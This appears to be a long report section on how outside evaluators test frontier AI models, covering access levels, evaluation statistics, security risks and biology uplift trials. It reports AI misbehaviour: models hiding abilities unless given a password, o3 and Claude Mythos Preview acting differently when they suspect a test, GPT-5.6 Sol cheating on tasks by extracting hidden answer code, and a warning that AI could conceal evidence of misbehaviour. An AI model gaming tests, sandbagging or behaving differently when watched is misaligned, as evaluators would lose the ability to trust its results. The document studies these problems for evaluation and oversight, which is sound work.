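The best evidence comes from experiments where researchers knew a model had an ability it did not normally show. Che and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, studied methods for removing harmful abilities from language models. They tried to restore the abilities with five kinds of attack that changed only the input and six that changed the model's activations or weights. Fine-tuning could undo the leading removal methods within 16 training steps, each a single update of the weights on a small batch of examples. An evaluator who could only send prompts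 might have concluded that the abilities were gone.

Che and colleagues also found that the success of attacks on the model's internals predicted how well unseen input attacks would work, and tended to give a cautious estimate. An evaluator could therefore use fine-tuning to estimate how well a model would resist prompts that nobody has invented yet. This is useful even for a closed model whose users can't change its weights.

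In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. They hid the ability in two ways, one standard and one new and designed to resist recovery. On multiple-choice questions, clever prompting recovered the full ability from both kinds of model, while steering the activations failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the more resistant models.

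Deeper access does not guarantee a better result. Steering requires access to activations, yet it did worse than prompting on the multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning has the strongest support in these experiments, so evaluators who can add only one kind of access to black-box access should probably ask for that. Both teams worked with models whose internals they could access, and researchers had deliberately hidden or suppressed the abilities. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, so nobody outside the companies has measured how much it would add there.

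### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) bases its case for deeper access on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently. A deceptive model with this ability could behave well throughout a test and badly afterwards. Sometimes a model writes in its chain of thought that it may be in a test, and an evaluator with access to the raw text can see this. Apollo is concerned that models may also notice a test without writing it down.

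Working with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to find out whether the model behaves differently when it considers that it might be in a test. When the researchers removed passages where the model considered this, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, they inserted such passages and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the experiment is good evidence that these thoughts made the model behave better. It also required access that black-box evaluators normally lack.

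Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Mythos Preview was aware of being tested, even when the model did not say so. It found written signs in 0.8% of cases. Using probes and a tool that translates activations into words, it found internal signs in 6.5%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs by steering, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The 6.5% depends on how well the tools interpret the activations, and they can produce both false alarms and misses.

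Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. This goes beyond its evidence, which shows that awareness can change the behaviour of some models, but not that it distorts every kind of test. Most of the figures concern what models tend to do rather than what they are able to do, and a model that behaves better in a test has not necessarily hidden a skill. Apollo would itself use the access it asks for, which is another reason to examine its argument closely.

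A review by METR (2026) supports this concern. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the company's alignment tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible.

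Apollo's most persuasive recommendation is that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that it is unnecessary. If Anthropic bases a safety claim partly on steering, an outsider who cannot steer the model cannot check that part of the claim. Anthropic could provide this access without handing over the weights by offering an API with a setting that suppresses the internal signs of evaluation awareness, and letting the evaluator run its own tests with the setting on and off.

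### Two evaluations from 2026

OpenAI gave METR versions of GPT-5.6 Sol with and without guardrails, the raw chain of thought, and a guide to setting up the company's agent software. METR still could not reliably measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model would succeed half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%.

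The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task forbids, both of which METR defines as cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

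| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, so a few results can move the curve a long way.

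METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones at software and research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company it was checking.

More access might have helped METR find cheating, but it would not have supplied the missing long tasks. METR's staff still saw a measurement problem five months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

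METR had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days, half the time proposed for AL1. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR (2026) used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual reasoning problems. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment.

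Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this. Given METR's stated aims, that agreement offers limited support and is not an outside check on the threshold.

METR later studied the question with much deeper access to Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. In his reading, the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models made it untenable to hold that progress had not sped up. The scores of public models alone could still support that view, apart from one jump with Mythos.

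No amount of testing on Opus 5.5 could have provided this information. The later study also had newer data, so this is not a clean comparison of shallow and deep access. According to thezvi, the September system card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which fits within the later interval. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down, so readers cannot check that part of the argument.

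### When black-box access is enough

Black-box access is enough to confirm that a model can complete a dangerous task. It is also enough to test a product's safeguards against outsiders, because outside attackers have no deeper access. In an uplift trial, participants should use the model as real users would, so researchers may need a version that does not refuse, but they do not need token probabilities. Black-box access is also enough for repeating earlier tests after a minor update.

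Black-box tests are weakest when the evaluator wants to show that a model cannot do something. Suppose it sees no success in *n* independent runs. The highest success rate still compatible with that result, at the 95% confidence level, is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Solving for *p* gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The bound is about 26% for 10 runs, 5.8% for 50 and 1% for 300. For more than about 30 runs, it is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs, so halving the bound requires doubling the number of runs.

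If the true success rate is at the bound, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the evaluator has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So after 50 failures in 50 runs, an evaluator cannot rule out that the model would almost certainly succeed at least once for an attacker who tries 50 times. This matters less for a laboratory procedure, where each failed attempt may take weeks, than for an attack on software.

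Usage limits force evaluators to choose between testing many tasks and testing a few thoroughly. Suppose an evaluator has time for 150 long runs. If it spends them all on one task and sees no success, the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate is about 2%. If it instead gives thirty tasks five runs each and sees no success, the bound for each task is about 45%. An evaluator could start with many tasks and then spend most of its runs on those where the model came close. Developers could raise the usage limit at little risk, because more runs improve a black-box test without revealing anything new about the model's internals.

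The formula assumes that runs are independent and that the prompts and tools stay the same. More runs cannot make up for poor elicitation or sandbagging, but fine-tuning might. A reasonable minimum for claiming that a closed model lacks a dangerous ability is therefore a helpful-only version, the chain of thought, enough runs to give a useful bound, and at least one serious attempt at fine-tuning. White-box access matters more when the evaluator has reason to suspect sandbagging or when the claim is about how the model will behave outside testing.

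### What can go wrong

Hurel and colleagues describe seven ways in which outside access can harm a developer or the public. Someone might steal the model, tamper with it, get around its safeguards, or learn enough about its training to build a similar one. People can also expose sensitive material by accident, attackers can steal an evaluator's credentials, and access can stay open after the agreed period ends. Any of these could eventually let someone use the model in a real attack.

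The list draws on three workshops in late 2025 and on consultations, involving 39 experts in all. Google supported the project, and some participants came from AI companies, which have an interest in how outsiders see these risks. Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of their examples do not involve evaluators. The closest is the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA. Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers, and its weights then appeared on a public file-sharing network. The leak is a strong argument against sending evaluators the weights of a closed model, but it is little evidence of the danger of letting them fine-tune one through an API.

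Even black-box access can help a competitor copy a model through distillation, which means sending the model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Token probabilities reveal more, and Charnock and colleagues point to research that used them to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Companies have begun to restrict their products in response, sometimes in ways that hinder research. Help Net Security reports that API accounts created since 31 August 2026 cannot edit Opus 5.5's earlier context, because the restriction makes distillation harder. Apollo's experiment with o3 depended on editing the model's reasoning, and an evaluator with a new customer account would probably need Anthropic's help to do anything similar with Opus 5.5.

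Evaluators are attractive targets for attackers because they may hold credentials for unreleased models or for versions without safeguards. In March 2026, in one of METR's two security incidents that year, an attacker found a researcher's personal cloud computer, which a flaw had left open to the internet, and took a key to METR's account for public models. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR said its staff missed the theft because they were used to very heavy usage and odd error messages during evaluations. The developer had also provided the credits for free, so there was no bill to draw attention to the theft and no spending limit to stop it.

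In May, METR came under a sustained attack from people who appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. At about the same time, METR had accidentally left unpublished evaluation data accessible. The data was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models, but it included some output from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the problem. METR saw no sign that the attackers had discovered the flaw or taken any private data.

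METR's rules limited the damage in March. It keeps credentials for unreleased models, hidden chains of thought and versions without safeguards behind information barriers, and the researcher whose computer was exposed had no access to them. Three weeks of access to a helpful-only model could have been much more serious. A month before the theft, METR (2026) had described automated alerts, regular reviews of who has access, and security tests and audits at least once a year. The attacker got in through a machine outside METR's infrastructure, and METR later tightened its rules on putting credentials on such machines.

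Evaluation results can be dangerous too. A transcript may contain pathogen details or a working method for bypassing safeguards, and the evaluator has to protect the transcript for as long as it remains useful to an attacker. Deeper access tends to produce more such material. For example, an evaluator who fine-tunes a model to do harmful work creates a dangerous training set and a dangerous version of the model.

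Tests can also harm people outside them, as the Hugging Face breach showed. METR's president, Chris Painter, later gave the US Senate written testimony about that incident and wider patterns in the risks from AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*. After an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR reported in August that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The danger is greatest in the tests that reveal most about cyber capability, where evaluators give a strong model tools, a long time to work and no safeguards.

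### Reducing the risks

The simplest way to protect a model's weights is to keep them on the developer's computers and let evaluators work through a controlled API. The API can accept an evaluator's training data, fine-tune a copy of the model and return only the copy's answers, or it can apply steering without revealing the activations. The evaluator never has the weights, so it cannot lose them. This arrangement does not prevent distillation, misuse of a helpful-only model or theft of the evaluator's credentials. The developer may also be able to see the evaluator's questions as they arrive, and could train later models on them.

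A secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer, can protect both sides by running the evaluator's tests and the developer's model together without either party seeing the other's material. Charnock and colleagues caution that enclaves need to become more efficient for computations on this scale and still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. For now, they may be more practical for checking a dataset or running a fixed set of questions than for weeks of exploratory work.

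Evaluators can also work on the developer's premises or inside its systems, where the company can supervise access to documents and activations. METR has tried a version of this. In a study published in March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents. In another, published in October, a different staff member did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both studies found new vulnerabilities. But each took one or two people three weeks and covered only one company's monitoring, and few evaluators could spare the staff to do this for every important model.

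Ordinary security practices address much of the remaining risk. Developers can give evaluators accounts that expire automatically, limit each person's access to what their work requires, and record who opened which files. They can also appoint one person to coordinate an evaluation so that it takes less staff time. Confidentiality agreements discourage deliberate leaks, but they would not have stopped either attack on METR. Spending limits and alerts might have ended the March theft sooner, and METR has since added alerts where it can.

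Charnock and colleagues believe that, with protections of this kind, AL2 is unlikely to create serious security problems. The METR incidents are consistent with that, since both began with exposed systems and neither involved an evaluator's access to model internals. But they are weak evidence about white-box access, because so few outsiders have had it. Developers could learn more by starting with one experienced evaluator and a short list of permitted operations, and by having an outside party test the security of the whole arrangement before using it with any sensitive model.

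For cyber tests, the most important protection is an environment isolated from real systems. Evaluators should check the isolation before connecting a model, because they may not notice a flaw until the model has used it. They also need records that the model cannot alter. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said developers should protect monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

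Isolation makes some tests less realistic. A model may recognise that the network is artificial, and evaluators cannot measure how well it would find information or tools on the open internet. They can copy websites into the environment or allow a few supervised connections, but they must configure each connection correctly.

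## What have uplift trials found, and with which models?

Few studies have measured how much AI helps people do dangerous work by comparing people who have AI with people who don't. Most of these studies are in biology, usually with small groups or written tasks. The largest laboratory trial, in the summer of 2025, let participants choose among models from three developers and found no clear benefit on its main measure. Another study from about the same time used many of the same models on computer-based tasks and found a large benefit.

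### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 beginners, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks of laboratory work from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The paper on the trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describes five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were micropipetting (measuring tiny volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, production of a harmless virus and RNA quantification.

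Participants knew the goal of each task but got no instructions, so they had to find a method and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

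The researchers decided in advance to judge the trial mainly by how many people completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four (one-sided P = 0.759).

| Task | With AI | Internet alone | Ratio (95% interval) |
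|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The paper states the percentages for cell culture and the core tasks. The others follow from the ratios and differences it reports.

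Cell culture gave the clearest sign of a benefit. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). That comparison excludes people based on their attendance after random assignment, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. It therefore suggests that AI helped but does not establish it.

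When they planned the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, a gain of 21.6 percentage points. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted a gain of 15 points. The 95% interval for the actual difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. This includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but the interval also makes gains of the predicted size very unlikely for these people and these models.

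Smaller gains remain possible, and some would matter. For example, doubling a completion rate of 6.6% would add 6.6 percentage points, which is within the interval. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting such a doubling with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of some benefit. This analysis uses much more of the data than the main result, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers chose it after seeing the results.

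They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. At 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. These results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. A further analysis used the furthest step each person reached and estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people progress, depending on the task.

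The participants' conversations with the models may explain why AI did not help more. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for molecular cloning they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for cloning materials sooner than the internet group but got the list right at about the same rate. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think AI was less useful, while the internet group grew more confident that it would have helped them.

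### What a pool of models can show

The researchers chose models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI because those companies' models did best on three sets of biology tests in mid-2025. They blocked models from all other developers. At the start, participants could use Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the Gemini 2.5 series, and several OpenAI models, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. They could switch between models or use several at once. Safety classifiers were off throughout.

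The researchers added new models from these companies as they were released. They added GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended, so the result provides little evidence about either model. By volume of text, OpenAI's models accounted for 41.7% of use, Gemini 2.5 for 32.6% and Claude for 25.7%. Individual participants' use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens.

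The statistician randomised access to this pool and nothing else. If Yᵢ(pool) is 1 when person *i* would succeed with the pool and 0 otherwise, and Yᵢ(internet) is the same for the internet alone, then the trial estimates

effect of access = average of [Yᵢ(pool) − Yᵢ(internet)].

This formula does not include the effect of any single model, and nobody can work it out from the result. Suppose a third of participants rely on each of three developers' models. If one developer's models raise the success rate of the people relying on them by 30 percentage points and the other models have no effect, access to the pool raises the overall rate by 10 points. The result would be the same if each developer's models raised it by 10 points. The pool could also help more than any single model, because people can compare answers and stop using a model that keeps misleading them.

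The usage figures do not solve this problem. People chose which models to use, so those who preferred Claude may have differed in skill or patience from those who preferred Gemini. The volume of text also depends partly on how long a model's answers are.

For some decisions, the effect of the whole pool of models is more useful to know than the effect of one. A real beginner can open accounts with several companies, and a trial of one model would not measure what that person gains from using several together. But a real beginner would normally face safety classifiers, which these participants did not. The trial therefore comes closer to showing what beginners could get from the models if the classifiers failed, although the participants' tasks were harmless.

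One of the researchers, writing for METR, puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million. That is less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, and more than the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. Four people worked on the trial for over a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding a model to the pool adds little to the total. Measuring each developer's contribution would cost much more, because each developer's models would need their own group of participants. With about 75 people per group, as originally planned, three developer groups and an internet group would require 300 participants.

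The researcher also counted four new frontier models released during the trial, and the paper did not appear until February 2026. Partly for that reason, the METR article proposes running such trials regularly.

### Similar models, computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied work that people can do entirely on a computer ("in silico"). Its eight sets of biology tasks included the Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from many fields. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

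The study had 57 participants in two cohorts. Ten people without a scientific background worked through the six written and multiple-choice benchmarks over two months, switching between tasks with and without AI in a fixed, non-random order. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They worked on the two sets of longer tasks, usually one task each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI.

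Participants in the AI group could use o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models, as well as Gemini Deep Research, a tool that searches the internet and writes reports. The researchers added Claude Opus 4 when it came out halfway through the trial, but only 11% of participants used it. As in the Active Site trial, participants could combine models, so the results measure the effect of access to the whole set rather than to any one model. The comparison group had the internet without AI.

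The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high, so people with AI still got most answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as 4.16 times "more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds, not of accuracy.

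AI helped on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the average score was 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, and on a test about human pathogens, it was 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without. The largest gain was on a programming task that involved designing DNA fragments, where the score rose from 16.7% to 77.8%. The exception was Long-Form Virology, where people scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. The researchers had given both groups the paper that task was based on, so AI had less to add. They had also accidentally left part of the instructions out of the version for human participants.

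The models often did better alone than when beginners used them. On a molecular biology test, beginners with AI scored 25.3% and the models alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 42.2% and 60.5%. The two were nearly equal on the human pathogens test, where the average model scored 41.1%. Bean and colleagues found a similar gap in their medical experiment, where people did not get the full benefit of the models' medical knowledge.

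On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, people with AI scored 27.8%, higher than the best model alone (21.1%) and the average model (10.7%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that people add the most on open-ended questions. Another possible explanation is that a few participants found the exact questions posted online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on this benchmark early.

The models' safeguards stayed on. According to the paper, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This is weaker evidence than a direct test of the safeguards, because participants who didn't mention a refusal may never have met one, and some of the questions may not have triggered any safeguard.

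The results on the six written benchmarks come from only ten people, so it is uncertain how well they apply to other beginners. They are still good evidence that people with no training in biology can get much better answers to specialist questions with AI.

### Why both results can be right

The models probably do not explain the different results, because participants in both studies could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The safeguards cannot explain the difference either, because they were on in the study that found a large effect, while the classifiers were off in the study that did not.

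The kind of work is a better explanation. A person answering a question on a screen can finish the task by copying the model's answer, if it is correct. In a laboratory, the person still has to carry out the instructions by hand, notice when something has gone wrong and start again. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

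This cannot be the whole explanation. In the Active Site trial, AI seemed to help with cell culture, a hands-on skill, but not with molecular cloning, where part of the difficulty is analysing sequences on a computer. In the in silico study, AI helped a great deal with a DNA design task. Participants in that task could program, which may have made it easier to check or process the models' output. Neither study tested this explanation.

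The baseline also affects how much improvement a trial can show. More than half of Active Site's internet group succeeded at cell culture without AI, which left limited room for improvement, while the internet group in the in silico study got only about 5% of answers right. But the effects still differ when both are measured as odds ratios. With AI, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for cell culture and 4.16 times as high for the computer tasks.

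The two studies also measured success differently. A benchmark scores each question separately, while Active Site's main outcome required success at three tasks. Only 15.6% of the AI group completed one of those tasks, molecular cloning, so no more than 15.6% could have completed all three, however much AI helped with the other two.

An evaluator therefore should not use either result to correct the other. The in silico study is better evidence about whether a beginner can get specialist answers, and the Active Site trial is better evidence about whether a beginner can use those answers in a laboratory.

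### Earlier studies of one or a few models

In 2024, OpenAI compared 50 experts and 50 students with and without GPT-4 on written questions about creating biological threats. It found at most a mild improvement over the internet alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. That year, RAND reported on 15 teams that planned biological attacks on paper. Plans from teams with AI were about as viable as plans from teams without it. RAND used models from the summer of 2023 and did not name them.

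*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists these studies alongside later ones by Anthropic. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In 2025, Anthropic reported that people with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as a comparison group, and people with Claude Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safety rules. In a separate laboratory test with eight people, Anthropic found no evidence of uplift.

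These studies found no measurable effect with 2023 models and a large one with 2025 models. The models probably improved, but the tasks, scoring and participants also changed, so we cannot tell from these studies how much of the difference came from the models. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 avoids part of that problem by testing both models in one study, but it had only eight to ten people per condition, too few to conclude that Opus 4 was really more helpful.

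### A larger trial of one unreleased model

Gupta and colleagues, most of them current or former Amazon staff, also ran their own, much larger trial, published in July 2026. They report 527 participants, although the group sizes in their results add up to 531. Participants needed basic knowledge of the relevant science, except in the nuclear part. Each wrote a plan for an attack with chemical, biological or radiological material, or for smuggling nuclear material, and nobody carried out any part of their plan.

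The trial had three groups:

- The first planned for a day with an internet search engine, then revised the same plan with the model on a second day.
- Another group planned for one day with the search engine only.
- The last had the model from the start and also worked for one day.

This let the researchers measure separately how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which involved the model.

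The researchers called an improvement material uplift only if it was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons and equal to at least 10% of the rating scale. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones. By this standard, the trial found material uplift only for radiological plans, and biology was the area of least concern.

The model may have helped even where a result fell below that standard. Only 35 to 49 people in each area used the model from the start, and the correction made moderate improvements harder to detect. Experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 19% of the sampled biological cases and 69% of the chemical ones. So a model can give expert-level instruction without making beginners' plans measurably better than those they could write with a search engine. The trial could not test whether better plans would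 lead to more successful attacks.

Unlike Active Site, Gupta and colleagues gave participants only one model, so they could estimate that model's effect. But they name neither the model nor its developer, so outsiders cannot compare the result with the model's benchmark scores or tell which product it applies to. The team was able to have the model's training changed after the trial, which suggests that the model was Amazon's own.

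The result also applies to a version that the developer never released to the public. After the trial, the developer trained the model further and updated its content filter. Gupta and colleagues report that the changed model no longer exceeded their thresholds. This is evidence that the changes reduced how much help people could get, but it does not show that the underlying model had lost the ability to give that help.

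The table below lists the main studies that compared people with AI to people without it. Their results are on different scales, so a larger number does not necessarily mean a more dangerous model. A dash means the setting is missing from Gupta and colleagues' summary of the earlier studies.

| Study | Models | Safeguards | Participants | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 and a research variant | – | 50 experts and 50 students | Internet | At most a mild gain, not significant |
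| RAND, 2024 | Unnamed models from summer 2023 | – | 15 teams | Internet | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025, main trial | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 8 to 10 per condition | Comparison group | 2.53 times as high with Opus 4, 1.70 with Sonnet 4 |
| Anthropic, 2025, laboratory test | Claude, version not specified | – | 8 people | Comparison group | No evidence of uplift |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pool including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude models | On | 10 without a scientific background, 47 with one | Internet without AI | Accuracy up from about 5% to just over 17% |
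| Active Site trial | Pool from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Classifiers off | 153 beginners | Internet without AI | Core tasks completed by 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Gupta and colleagues | One unnamed model before release | Before later safeguards | 527 non-experts | Internet search engine | Material uplift for radiological plans only |

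## When does a finding about one model hold for others?

Most uplift trials cover one model or a small pool, but readers often treat the results as findings about AI in general. People can draw three different conclusions from such a trial:

- The model in the trial gives uplift.
- At least one available model gives uplift.
- Current models give uplift on average.

A convincing trial of one available model can show that at least one available model gives uplift, but not that available models give uplift on average. For example, if one model raises a success rate by 20 percentage points and nine others each lower it by 5, as a model can by misleading people, the average effect is a loss of 2.5 points.

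A null result on one model cannot show that no available model gives uplift, or that the average uplift is zero, because another model might help a great deal. To rule out uplift from every available model, an evaluator would have to test them all or have good reason to think the untested ones are no more helpful than those tested.

Even a positive result needs two checks before anyone applies it to available models. The first is whether the version that the researchers tested is available, which it was not in Gupta and colleagues' trial. The second is whether the result could be due to chance. If a researcher runs independent tests of 13 useless models for a benefit at the 5% level, there is a 49% probability that at least one will appear to help.

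Which claim evaluators should test depends on the decision it will inform. A developer deciding whether to launch a model needs to know about that model. A government preparing for biological attacks needs to know whether any available model helps attackers, since they can choose the most useful one. An economist forecasting productivity needs the average across models, preferably weighted by how much people use each one.

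### Why more participants cannot replace more models

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, which the psychologist Herbert Clark named in 1973, to language models. In Clark's example, two experimenters want to compare nouns with verbs in general, but each tests only a small selection of words. The 2024 paper describes the mistake as assuming that a detail of the experiment does not matter when it does. Evaluators can make the same mistake in an uplift trial by assuming that the choice of model does not matter.

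The size of the problem depends on how much the effect varies between models. Let μ be the average effect over all the models an evaluator wants to draw conclusions about, and let uₘ be the difference between model *m*'s effect and that average. The variance of these differences is σ². If the evaluator tests *M* models, the estimated average is

estimate = μ + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M)/M + e,

where *e* is the sampling error that comes from testing a limited number of people. If *e* has standard deviation *s*, and the models are independent draws from the same population, then

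variance of the estimated average = σ²/M + s².

A prediction for a new model is less certain, because the new model has its own difference from the average. This adds another σ²:

variance of the prediction = σ²(1 + 1/M) + s².

Suppose σ is 10 percentage points and *s* is 5. A trial with 400 people, half of them with AI, has a sampling error of about 5 points if roughly half succeed. The evaluator can divide the 200 people with AI among several models without changing *s*, because the average still uses everyone's results. The table gives errors as standard deviations, in percentage points.

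| Models tested | Participants | Error of the average | Error of a prediction for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 11.2 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 10.3 | 14.4 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 10.0 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 400 | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 5.6 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 400 | 5.9 | 11.6 |

Testing only one model leaves an error of 10 points in the estimated average, even with an unlimited number of participants. Testing four models with the original 400 people gives a smaller error. Adding models helps much less with predicting the result for another model, because the error in that prediction can never fall below σ, however many models and people the evaluator tests.

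The ordinary confidence interval from a one-model trial does not include this uncertainty. In the example, it would extend about 10 points on either side of the result, while a 95% interval for a new model would extend 29 points if σ were known and the effects were normally distributed. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* warns of the same confusion in medicine, where researchers combine many studies of one treatment. A confidence interval describes how precisely they know the average effect, not how widely the effects vary.

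If σ were only 2 points, the prediction error after testing one model would be 5.7 points, mostly from sampling, and that model would represent the others quite well. But a trial of one model gives no estimate of σ, because we can't tell from its data how much that model differs from the average.

### How well can a few models reveal the variation?

Statisticians who combine medical studies use a prediction interval for the effect in a new study. The same method works here if each model counts as a study. The usual formula, as given in *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?*, is

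estimated average ± t × √(σ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the average and *t* is a multiplier from the t-distribution with *M* − 2 degrees of freedom. The formula therefore needs at least three models. With three, *t* is 12.7 for a 95% interval. Using the values above, the interval would extend 160 points on either side, which is meaningless for a success rate. With four models it would be 53 points, and with thirteen, 25.

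Even these figures assume that the researchers' estimate of σ is correct. With six models and negligible sampling error, an estimate of 10 points would be compatible with a true σ anywhere from about 6 to 25. The same problem affected an experiment in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested six models without human users. Differences between the models accounted for about 36% of the variance in one type of hallucination, but the paper acknowledges that six models give a very imprecise estimate of that variation.

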